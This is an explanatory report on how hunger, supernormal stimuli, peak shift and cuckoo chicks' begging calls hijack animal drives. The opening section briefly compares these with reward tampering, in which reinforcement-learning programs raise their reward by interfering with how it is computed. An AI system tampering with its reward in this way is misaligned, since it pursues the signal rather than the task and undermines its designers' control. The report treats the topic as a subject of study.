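# How addiction and supernormal stimuli hijack biological drives, and how this compares with reward tampering in machines

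## What is a biological drive, and what does it mean to hijack one?

A biological drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that moves an animal to act and weakens when the animal meets a need. Drives respond to cues such as sweetness, because an animal cannot directly measure the calories in a fruit before eating it. Something else can therefore supply the cue without the calories, as a diet drink does. Engineers meet a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a computer program to increase a numerical reward. Some programs learn to raise the reward by interfering with the process that computes it or with the information that process uses. Researchers call this reward tampering, and the broader term wireheading covers the same shortcut in brains and machines. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) introduces a study of tampering programs by observing that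 relieving hunger directly can bypass what hunger is for. Metoyer uses the comparison only as motivation and makes no claim about evolved drives. This report examines how far the comparison holds.

### A sweet taste without the energy

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no calories. In *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025), Cassano, Barrile and colleagues cut one group of mice to 40% of their usual food and let another group eat freely. For four hours a day, before the restricted group's meal, both groups could drink saccharin solution or water. The well-fed mice drank little and showed no preference. The hungry mice drank more saccharin from the second day to the fourth, while their water intake stayed flat.

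Hunger evolved to secure energy. In this cage, it responded to sweetness and made the animals drink. Sweetness is a proxy for energy, meaning a signal that a drive responds to in place of the thing it evolved to secure. The animals' hunger worked normally, making a sweet taste worth more to them when food was short, but sweetness was no longer linked to energy. Hijacking a drive means redirecting it in this way, by supplying its proxy without the benefit that the proxy normally indicates.

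Cassano and colleagues also looked for the cells responsible. AgRP neurons, in a region at the base of the brain called the hypothalamus, become active when an animal is short of energy. Activating them in well-fed mice raised saccharin intake. Inhibiting them in food-restricted mice cut intake to about 28% of the control level on the second day and 51% on the third, but by the fourth day the two groups no longer differed significantly. The evidence that these neurons are necessary is weaker than the evidence that activating them raises intake, because the treatment only partly silenced the cells and an analysis across all the days found no significant effect.

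Mice can also tell saccharin from sugar when they are offered both. *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* found that mice of both sexes clearly preferred a sucrose solution to a saccharin solution.

### Homeostasis, reflexes and drives

Hunger is part of homeostasis, the regulation of a bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, within the range that keeps the organism alive. *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century French physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that a stable internal environment is the condition of a free and independent life. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later coined the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same", because the variables move within limits. The usual mechanism is negative feedback, in which a departure from the range triggers a response that reduces the departure. Ctesibius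 of Alexandria used negative feedback in a water clock in the third century BC. A float sank with the water level and opened a valve, then rose with the incoming water and closed it.

Much of this regulation, such as shivering when cold, needs no decision by the animal. A drive involves the whole animal, and it differs from a reflex in what the animal is prepared to do. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) describes a chicken pecking at small grains as making a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. In its account, an animal is in a motivational state when it will perform an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, because the action leads to the goal.

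Hunger passes that test. In an experiment reported in *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, researchers used light to stimulate AgRP neurons in mice with unlimited food. The mice went through a learned sequence of actions that had previously earned them a reward only when they were fasting, so they had the drive to eat without needing food.

Rolls argues that evolution gains a great deal when genes specify which stimuli are rewarding and leave the actions open. An animal can then learn an almost unlimited number of ways to reach a goal, whereas a fixed response would have to be specified separately for every stimulus. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the animal can learn to repeat any action that produces the rewarding stimulus, whether that is pressing a lever for saccharin or visiting a tree for fruit.

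### Reward as the reduction of a drive

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce drives. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the proposal into mathematics. Each need, h, is the distance between a bodily variable and its set point, the value towards which the body regulates it. In the simplest version, the drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and reward is the fall in D:

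D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + …

reward = D before − D after

If hunger is 0.5 and a meal reduces it by 0.3, the drive falls from 0.25 to 0.04, giving a reward of 0.21. If hunger is only 0.3, the same meal reduces the drive from 0.09 to zero, giving a reward of 0.09. The hungrier animal gets more than twice as much reward from the same food. Eating too much can make the reward negative, because squaring counts distance equally on either side of the set point. An animal with a hunger of 0.1 that eats the same meal ends up 0.2 past its set point, so its reward is 0.01 − 0.04, or −0.03. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about an overfed animal.

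The squared sum treats needs as independent, but real needs interact. Hunger, for instance, suppresses sexual behaviour. The general formula raises each distance to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the total. With n = 4 and m = 2, reducing thirst from 0.5 to 0.2 is still worth 0.21 to an animal with no other need, but it is worth only about 0.10 to an animal whose hunger is also at 0.5.

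Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which collects as much of this reward as it can also keeps its body as close as it can to the set points. Let γ, a number below 1, be the discount on each further step into the future. The rewards along a path from the initial drive D₀ add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive does not change, so the only way to raise the total is to lower the drives that come after it. (The same identity limits how much reward a learner can collect, which becomes important once engineers give such drives to machines.)

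Digestion is slow, so on this account the brain computes reward from an estimate of the relief to come, based on taste and smell. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable coincide only as long as that estimate is unbiased. The proof depends on this condition, and saccharin violates it. In the earlier example of an animal with a hunger of 0.5, a first portion of real food gives a reward of 0.21, a second gives 0.03, and a third, well past the set point, gives −0.15. If saccharin produces the same estimate, the first portion also gives 0.21. But it leaves hunger at 0.5, so each further portion gives 0.21 as well, until something corrects the estimate.

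An experiment David McFarland published in 1969 separates the estimate from the benefit in the opposite direction. Thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water got a new key instead. For one group, the new key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals took up pecking it, then slowed down as their thirst went. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and they never took up pecking it. The reward therefore depended on the sensation of drinking, but water by either route counted towards satiety, and how soon the animals stopped depended on the total they had received.

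Hull's original theory had trouble with such results. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts how Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that a sweet taste with virtually no nutritive value could still reward an animal. This makes sense if the reward depends on an estimate of how much the food will relieve hunger, since that estimate can be wrong. The same review describes a finding that this explains less well, that hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates. If sweetness were rewarding only as expected relief from hunger, the well-fed rats should have pressed less. These rats don't fit the formula, although the mice of Cassano and colleagues do, so drive reduction probably explains only part of the appeal of sweetness.

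Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a bonus, T, to the reward from very palatable food, regardless of the animal's need. In the squared version, a portion that reduces hunger by 0.3 is normally worth 0.21 at a hunger of 0.5. A bonus of 0.06 raises this to 0.27, the portion's normal value at a hunger of 0.6, so the bonus has the same effect as overstating hunger by 0.1. When given such food, their simulated animals settled above the set point. The bonus describes overeating more than it explains it, because the theory doesn't determine its size.

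### Where a drive can be hijacked

Something can hijack this process by changing the stimulus outside the animal, the internal signal of an outcome's value, or the value that the animal learns from that signal.

With gull models and cuckoo chicks, the hijacking happens at the stimulus. A gull chick pecks at a painted model of a parent's bill, and a warbler feeds the cuckoo in its nest. Each bird's brain works normally but responds to the wrong object. Neither case fits the formula neatly. By Rolls's criterion, the chick's peck is closer to a reflex than to a drive. Parental care has no obvious set point, and Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulated variable behind them. They add that survival is itself a means to reproduction, which parents sometimes put first.

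Engineered food also acts through the senses, but part of its effect may come from acting on the brain's internal reward signal. Very palatable food triggers a strong release of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to learning from reward, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. Stimulating the opioid receptors there makes animals eat more, especially fatty food. Engineered food therefore hijacks the drive mainly through the stimulus and partly through the internal signal, though the size of the internal part is hard to measure.

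Addictive drugs act on the internal signal. They reach the brain through the blood and alter its chemistry, so they don't need to resemble anything an animal has evolved to seek. According to the leading account, dopamine neurons carry a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If so, a drug that raises dopamine can register as a better outcome than expected when nothing good has happened.

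Some internal signals are checked against later evidence. According to *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, the sight or smell of food quiets hunger neurons within seconds, in proportion to the meal that follows. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* describes how they stay quiet only if the gut then confirms that nutrients have arrived. A drug that acts directly on the brain's value signal bypasses this kind of check, which a false sensory cue would still have to pass.

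Drugs also affect the learned value. A learner that expects nothing, receives a signal of 0.21 and corrects half of its error each time will value the action at 0.105 after one trial, about 0.16 after two, and soon close to 0.21. It learns in the same way when the signal is false, and what it has learned can outlast the cause. Rats that received alcohol after a distinctive cue, day after day, learned to counter the drop in body temperature that alcohol causes. When the cue came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Several sessions of the cue alone weakened the response, so this learning is reversible, but taking away the drug does not by itself undo it.

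### Purposes that come from life and purposes that come from a designer

The float in Ctesibius's clock regulates a water level much as a body regulates its blood sugar. A jammed float makes the clock tell the wrong time, but an animal dies if its blood sugar goes far enough out of range. Many philosophers and some engineers think this difference matters. They say a living thing has intrinsic purposes, which come from how it makes and maintains itself, whereas a clock has only designed purposes, which a maker, trainer or user gave it.

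Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, treat homeostasis as an intrinsic motivation of every living creature and connect it with having a vulnerable body that becomes harder to look after as it deteriorates. But *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* points out that systems biology regards homeostasis more as an outcome than a goal, and that nobody knows what goals, if any, biological systems have.

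The drive-reduction formula applies equally well to animals and machines, so it can't determine whether a system has a biological drive. Metoyer gave a program three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, and rewarded it by the amount their squared sum fell, using the same equation that describes a hungry animal. But the designer chose those needs to help the program find keys and unlock doors in a simulated maze, and the program isn't harmed if they go unmet.

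Hunger is as good a candidate for an intrinsic purpose as any in biology, yet a bottle of saccharin is enough to redirect some of it. Are drives rooted in staying alive any harder to exploit than goals that somebody gave to a machine?

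## Why do animals prefer exaggerated imitations to the real thing?

Saccharin works as an imitation of sugar, but mice prefer sugar when they can choose between the two. Other imitations draw a stronger response than the natural stimuli they resemble. Biologists call these artificial or exaggerated imitations supernormal stimuli, and the best-known example comes from gull chicks.

### The red patch and the striped rod

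An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard models of gull heads and counted their pecks to find out which features of the parent triggered them.

Tinbergen argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in the breeding season, attacked crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than realistic models without the red. Robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Tinbergen also cited a count by the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe, in which two gull chicks pecked 66 times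 at a stuffed head with a red patch and 26 times at one whose patch Goethe had painted yellow.

Tinbergen's data sheets showed that chicks had pecked more at a bill with a black patch than at one with a red patch. He left the sheets behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate later studied them, according to Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate. Tinbergen blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he later adjusted the figures to allow for this. He eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

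In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran two versions of Tinbergen's experiment with replicas of his models. When they showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, it again wasn't the chicks' favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks preferred the red patch, and the ranking of the other models stayed the same. The chicks had lost interest in the red model after seeing it so often. They do prefer red, but the evidence comes more from the 2009 study than from Tinbergen's original experiment.

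The supernormal result came from other tests, which Tinbergen published with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. They changed the models one feature at a time and found that a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective object was a thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, though it barely looked like a gull.

Tinbergen and Perdeck did no statistical tests on this result, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a flat model of an adult's head 17.1 times. In another, with 22 chicks, the figures were 20.9 and 10.4. In a further test with 22 chicks, they were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the effect is real, but its size ranged from a doubling to almost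 nothing, mainly because the response to the model head varied so much.

In the experiment where the rod doubled the pecking, Ross-Smith also gave the ordinary head one feature of the rod at a time.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with white stripes over the red patch | 17.1 |
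| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The separate gains from the four features add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the rod and the head. The chicks respond as though they were adding up features, so an object that looks nothing like a parent can draw many pecks. Adding the gains did not predict the response to models that had three of the features at once. Chicks pecked at most of those nearly as fast as at the rod, perhaps because they were already close to their maximum rate.

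Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because it resembled the parent's bill seen from below, which is how a crouching chick might first see it. But when Ross-Smith built a model of that view, chicks pecked it no more than the side view. The explanation also can't account for the supernormal response in gull species without a red patch. The rod may instead look like a worm or a small fish. In a 1981 experiment, chicks called out when shown a model head but were nearly silent with a rod, even though they pecked it vigorously. If they took the rod for food, it isn't an exaggerated imitation of the parent. Ross-Smith found some support for this, since chicks also chose food that was striped, red or thin, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

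Exaggeration doesn't always strengthen a response. In 1959 Hailman showed five bill shapes to nine laughing gull chicks in North Carolina (*Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*). The long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks a minute and the normal one 26.8. With so few chicks the difference was not statistically significant, but the long, thin bill showed no sign of the advantage it has with herring gulls. Laughing gulls do have supernormal responses to other objects, according to Ross-Smith, so this result concerns only one particular exaggeration.

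### Eggs that no bird could lay

Nesting birds make similar choices. In a case Tinbergen made famous, an oystercatcher with a choice between its own egg and a giant dummy egg tried to sit on the dummy. Ross-Smith also lists supernormal preferences for egg size or colour in herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

Colour and contrast can have the same effect as size. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes a 1937 experiment in which the plovers preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles. Herring gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, but did not reliably prefer pure white.

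No oystercatcher has ever hatched a chick from an egg that size, so a preference for giant eggs can't have evolved by helping the birds reproduce. It must be a side effect of something else.

### How a preference overshoots

Experiments show that this preference can arise from learning. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a light of a similar colour. When he tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at one they had never been rewarded for, on the far side of 550 from the unrewarded training colour. Psychologists call this peak shift. The closer the unrewarded training colour was to 550, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained only with the 550-nanometre light showed no shift.

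Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937, and Clark Hull developed it further. When a stimulus is rewarded, the animal becomes attracted to it and, to a lesser degree, to similar ones. When a stimulus goes unrewarded, the animal learns to avoid it, and the avoidance spreads to similar stimuli in the same way. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the attraction minus the avoidance.

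Suppose an animal finds a reward at size 10 and nothing at size 8. Let attraction be a bell curve with its centre at 10 and a height of 1, and avoidance a bell curve with its centre at 8 and a height of 0.5. Both have a width (standard deviation) of 2. The response to an object of size x is then

response = e^(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5 × e^(−(x − 8)²/8)

At size 10, attraction is 1 and avoidance is 0.30, so the response is 0.70. At 10.6, attraction falls to 0.96 and avoidance to 0.21, so the response rises to its peak of 0.74, at a size larger than any the animal has been rewarded for. The peak shifts because the attraction curve is flat at size 10, where the avoidance curve is steepest, so a small step further from 8 reduces avoidance much more than attraction.

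The preference has a limit, since the response falls to 0.54 by size 12. It also depends on the two experiences being similar. If the avoidance curve is centred at 5, the peak moves back to about 10.1, in line with Hanson's results. Gull chicks' preference also has a limit. Ross-Smith found that they pecked a rod 4.5 mm thick 18.6 times in 30 seconds, compared with 15.7 times for a 12 mm rod and 13.3 times for a 1 mm rod.

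*Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* explains peak shift as a response to uncertainty. An animal can't always tell a good object from a bad one that looks similar. An object that looks slightly less like the bad ones is less likely to be bad, so preferring it can be sensible.

### What selection leaves uncorrected

Newly hatched chicks have had no such training, but natural selection can have a similar effect over many generations. In *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, Staddon (1975) argued that selection does not correct a preference for more extreme stimuli in a given direction if animals encounter no harmful examples in that direction.

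A nesting bird, for example, may come across pebbles and undersized eggs that will never hatch. A bird that prefers small objects wastes weeks keeping them warm and leaves fewer offspring, so selection pushes the preference away from small eggs. But if no nest ever contains an egg three times the normal size, preferring giant eggs does a bird no harm, so selection doesn't push the preference back. The undersized egg has the same role as the unrewarded colour in Hanson's experiment.

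A drive rooted in survival or reproduction may not be hard to exploit. Incubation directly serves reproduction, yet selection has fitted it only to the objects that the bird's ancestors met. The argument predicts that where a species prefers giant eggs, its ancestors faced no selection against that preference, but it allows for species that don't prefer them.

The difference between two bell curves always comes back down, so it can't explain all of this. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found two patterns. When a change, such as a new colour, rearranges a roughly constant amount of stimulation, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that stimulus. When a sound gets louder or a light gets brighter, responses often keep rising, and an unfamiliar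 stimulus can draw a much stronger response than any familiar one. The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses.

Ghirlanda and Enquist explain both patterns with a model that starts from the sense organs. It represents each stimulus as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell. They measure the overlap between two stimuli by multiplying the two activities in each cell and adding up the results. They then rank new stimuli by their overlap with the good stimulus minus their overlap with the bad one.

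A simplified eye looking at a plover's egg has two receptors, one pointed at a speckle and the other at the shell between speckles. Each gives a value from 0 for black to 1 for white. The egg is (0.3, 0.7), and the uniform brown nest floor is (0.5, 0.5). The egg's overlap with itself is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and its overlap with the nest is 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50. Its score is the difference, 0.08. A dummy with black speckles on white, (0, 1), overlaps with the egg by 0.70 and with the nest by 0.50, so it scores 0.20. The dummy scores higher because it differs from the nest in the same way as the egg, but by more. The score keeps rising as this difference grows, until the receptors reach their limits.

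The plovers' choice fits this model but supports it only weakly, because the experimenters tried no other kind of dummy. Better evidence comes from rats that learned to respond to only one of two noises, at 78 and 87 decibels. They responded more as the volume moved from that of the unrewarded noise towards that of the rewarded one, whichever was louder.

Some researchers have even argued that any system for recognising things will have such biases. In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak trained an artificial neural network, a program loosely modelled on nerve cells, to respond strongly to pictures of long-tailed males and weakly to short-tailed ones. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* (1993), they concluded that bias towards certain forms of a signal is inevitable, and that it could drive the evolution of longer tails even if these made males less likely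 to survive. *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995) objects that networks with so few units may not respond to exaggerated signals as real animals do, and so can't establish general principles of perception. The experiments on pigeons and rats don't have this weakness, so they are a better reason to expect such biases in animals.

### Beetles, bottles and evolutionary traps

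A chick that pecks at a rod for half a minute loses very little. Exaggeration can even benefit chicks in the wild. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers enlarged the red spot on one parent in pairs of yellow-legged gulls, the other parent doubled its feeding effort.

This preference can seriously harm other animals. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like a female's wing covers, but much bigger, and small bumps in the glass reflected light in a similar way. Ants attacked one male while he was trying to mate with a bottle. Edge's *Selection and Perception* points out that the males were also neglecting real females. Gwynne and Rentz recorded what individual males did but did not measure how many offspring the population lost.

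The beetles were in an evolutionary trap, where a cue that once led animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one because their surroundings have changed faster than their response to the cue. The same has happened to some dragonflies, which find water for their eggs by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Edge describes how pools of oil polarise light more strongly than water does. The dragonflies prefer the oil, and it kills them. For most of their history, preferring stronger polarisation did them no harm, which is the situation Staddon described.

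Learning from experience makes some innate responses much harder to trigger with imitations. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish that had grown up alone and would court a silvery ball, whereas males that had lived with other fish never courted any model, however lifelike. But animals can't learn from mistakes that kill them, as when a dragonfly dies in an oil pool.

Alternatively, the population can evolve. Once harmful imitations exist, selection can weaken the preference for them, provided that some individuals inherit a weaker version of it and survive to breed. This takes generations, while people can litter a roadside with bottles in one summer. Reports of trapped animals don't show how often populations escape in time, because those that escaped look like any other population and those that died out can no longer be studied.

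### Claims about people

The idea has become a popular explanation of modern life. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett argues that such stimuli help drive obesity, addiction to television and video games, and the wars of the past century. Some of the animal examples in this argument rest on direct comparisons. Male silver-washed fritillary butterflies responded more strongly to a rotating cylinder with brown stripes than to a live female. Other examples involve no exaggerated stimulus, such as a fighting fish that attacks its reflection or a hen that keeps laying after the farmer has taken her eggs.

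To show that something is supernormal for people, researchers would have to find that it provokes a stronger response than its natural counterpart. They can test this with sweetness, although people may overeat sweet food because of how the body regulates appetite, not because they prefer an exaggerated taste. It is hard to see what natural counterpart a war could be compared with. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses peak shift to help explain extreme traits and behaviours in general, but this is also a proposal rather than a measured effect.

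Peak shift occurs in people, but it can be fragile. In *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, volunteers learned to tell lines apart by their angle and showed a peak shift, though a smaller one than the theory under test predicted. Another group, told to treat the lines as the hands of a clock, showed no peak shift. Barrett maintains that the human brain gives people a unique ability to override misleading instincts. The clock experiment supports the claim that people can override a bias, since a short instruction removed it, but cichlids also learn to ignore imitations, so the ability may not be unique. The experiment was also an easy test of self-control, because people have no natural desire for lines.

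## How far can a brood parasite control its host?

The beer bottles attracted jewel beetles by accident, but brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, have evolved to exploit the species that raise their young. The best studied is the common cuckoo. In less than ten seconds, a female removes an egg from the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and lays one of her own in its place. The cuckoo chick hatches first and, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs out. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their weight.

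### The claim that hosts cannot resist

In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins compares the cuckoo chick's gaping mouth to a drug that acts on the foster parents' nervous systems, according to Last Minute Lecture's study guide *The Long Reach of the Gene*. If warbler foster parents cannot resist the chick, it should be able to make them work as hard as they physically can.

In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) instead emphasize unequal selection. They treat parasite and host as opponents in an arms race, each evolving in response to the other, and argue that the side under stronger selection may get ahead. They call this the life-dinner principle because a rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses the race loses only its dinner. Their abstract does not compare this with addiction.

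Dawkins argues in *The Extended Phenotype* (quoted in *Human Brood Parasite*, 2014) that every one of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled a host, but many of a warbler's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo, or may have bred successfully after raising one. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that 6% of British reed warbler nests contain a cuckoo egg. At that rate, there is a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) that ten nests in a row all escape, so selection on the warblers is much weaker than selection on the cuckoos.

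This can't be the whole explanation. Reed warblers often throw out eggs that look different from their own, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. Cuckoos threaten warblers at both stages, so a difference in how strongly selection acts on the two species doesn't explain why warblers reject eggs but not chicks.

### What makes a reed warbler bring food

In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether a cuckoo gets its food simply by being big. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks, but much less than they would have fed a cuckoo. The chicks also differed in how fast they called.

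| In the nest | Calls per second | Food from the parents |
|---|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 | A single chick's ration |
| One blackbird or thrush chick | About 1 | Similar to one warbler chick |
| Brood of reed warblers | 3.6 | A whole brood's ration |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 | Similar to a whole brood |

A cuckoo chick calls nearly 19 times as fast as a single warbler chick, and to a human ear it sounds like a nest full of them. The researchers therefore put loudspeakers beside the blackbird and thrush chicks. When the speakers played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed the substitute chick as much as they fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood worked equally well. The researchers also played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods, to check whether any extra noise would increase feeding. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased it, but those of a single warbler chick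 made no difference.

Further experiments pointed against the idea of an irresistible chick. In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found that reed warblers combine the sight and sound of begging, which together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so its visual display is weaker than a brood's. It gets as much food as a brood only because its calls make up for this.

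Calls can't fully replace the sight of open mouths. In *It's a jungle out there*, Spinney describes an experiment in which Kilner counted how many loads of food warblers brought to broods of two and four, with and without the recorded calls of another brood. The parents brought more food when a larger brood meant they saw more open mouths and heard more calls than when only the calls increased.

A simple sum shows how calling faster might make up for a lone cuckoo chick having one open mouth instead of the four it replaced. Suppose parents add the number of open mouths to 1.5 times the number of calls per second. A brood of four making 3.6 calls per second scores 4 + 1.5 × 3.6 = 9.4, and a cuckoo making 5.6 calls per second scores 1 + 1.5 × 5.6 = 9.4. If the cuckoo called only as fast as the brood, it would score 6.4, about a third less. The weight of 1.5 is chosen to make the totals match,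 and real parents respond to the area of the mouths rather than their number.

The cuckoo doesn't obtain an extraordinary amount of food this way. In *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, Kilner and Davies (1999) found that cuckoos in reed warbler nests grew about as fast as a brood of four warblers, and more slowly than a blackbird chick, which its own parents raise to a similar size. The cuckoos also begged more when they were hungrier. The evidence was mixed on whether cuckoos demand more than equally needy warblers, because two measures of need suggested opposite answers.

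Reed warblers bring more food than this when researchers add extra chicks to the nest, so they can work harder, at least for a while. A signal that the parents could not resist should have pushed them to that higher rate. Davies suggests that cuckoos may gain nothing by pushing them that far, since the warblers have not evolved to keep it up for weeks.

The limit comes from the rule warblers use to feed their own young, and it isn't a defence against cuckoos. It may save the parents some effort, but by the time it applies they have already lost all their own eggs.

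Other parasites make up for the shortage of mouths. Spinney describes a cuckoo in Japan with patches under its wings that match the colour of the host chicks' open mouths. It flashes the patches at the parents while calling, and they bring it as much food as it wants. The brown-headed cowbird of North America often leaves some of its nestmates alive, and cowbird chicks do best when one or two nestmates survive. Kilner suspects the extra mouths prompt the parents to bring more food, most of which the cowbird takes.

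### The same calls in a swallow's nest

If cuckoo begging calls worked on parent birds in general, they should also increase feeding in species whose nests cuckoos seldom lay in. Tian, Han and colleagues tested this with barn swallows in north-eastern China (*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, 2025). Cuckoos there mostly lay in the nests of Oriental reed warblers and only occasionally in those of swallows, although swallows elsewhere in China have raised cuckoos until they could fly.

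The researchers fixed a speaker near each nest when the swallow chicks were 12 or 13 days old and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. They began with a silent speaker. Then, in random order, they played the calls of swallow chicks and of cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers. They tested 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023, when they added the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows.

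The researchers expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but the calls reduced it. Fathers made fewer visits during either kind of cuckoo call than during silence or the calls of swallow chicks. Mothers made fewer visits only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos. Per chick, fathers still made fewer visits during those calls than during silence, but the recordings had no clear effect on mothers. The researchers suggest that fathers may be more sensitive to calls, or that mothers may make up for what fathers stop bringing, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

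The study is good evidence that cuckoo calls don't stimulate every species, but weaker evidence that swallows resist them. The cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recording. The team recorded only one swallow-raised cuckoo, using a phone, and it was older than the other chicks. Even the swallow recording did not reliably increase feeding, so the method may be poor at detecting increases. The nests also held a full brood of swallows, whereas a real cuckoo would have been alone.

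Tian and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result. Red-winged blackbirds live in North America, outside the common cuckoo's range, yet they brought more food in response to common cuckoo calls than to the calls of cowbirds, which do parasitise them. A species can therefore respond to cuckoo calls without any history with cuckoos. Its response seems to depend on whether the calls happen to fit the rule it uses for feeding its own chicks.

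Some cuckoos adjust their calls to that rule as they grow. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually grows up with superb fairy-wrens and at first calls like a fairy-wren chick. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how researchers moved young cuckoos to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, where the cuckoos gradually changed their calls until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. In West Africa, however, Levaillant's cuckoos sound like the young of their main host, the brown babbler, but not like those of a second host. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* suggests that the second host may not discriminate between calls.

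### Why hosts accept strange chicks

Rejection can cost more than it saves, even with eggs. Davies works this out for reed warblers whose nests may contain a cuckoo egg that closely resembles their own. A pair that accepts every egg keeps four eggs if no cuckoo has visited and ends up with nothing if one has. A pair that tries to reject the cuckoo's egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time. When it picks the right one, it still breaks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5. The average results are

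with a cuckoo egg: 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.75

without a cuckoo egg: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.6

Reed warblers that reject an egg gain 1.75 eggs on average if a cuckoo has laid in the nest and lose 0.4 if none has. Rejection is worthwhile only where cuckoos visit more than 19% of nests. In most places they visit fewer, so reed warblers usually do better to accept an egg that resembles their own.

Such confusion can't explain why hosts accept a huge chick with a bright red mouth. In 1993 the Israeli biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that they do so because of how birds learn what their young look like. Hosts learn to recognise their eggs from the first clutch they lay. If that clutch contains a cuckoo egg, they learn to accept both kinds, which harms them only if another cuckoo lays in their nest. A cuckoo chick, however, is soon the only chick in the nest. Parents that learned from it what their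 young look like would reject their own chicks for the rest of their lives.

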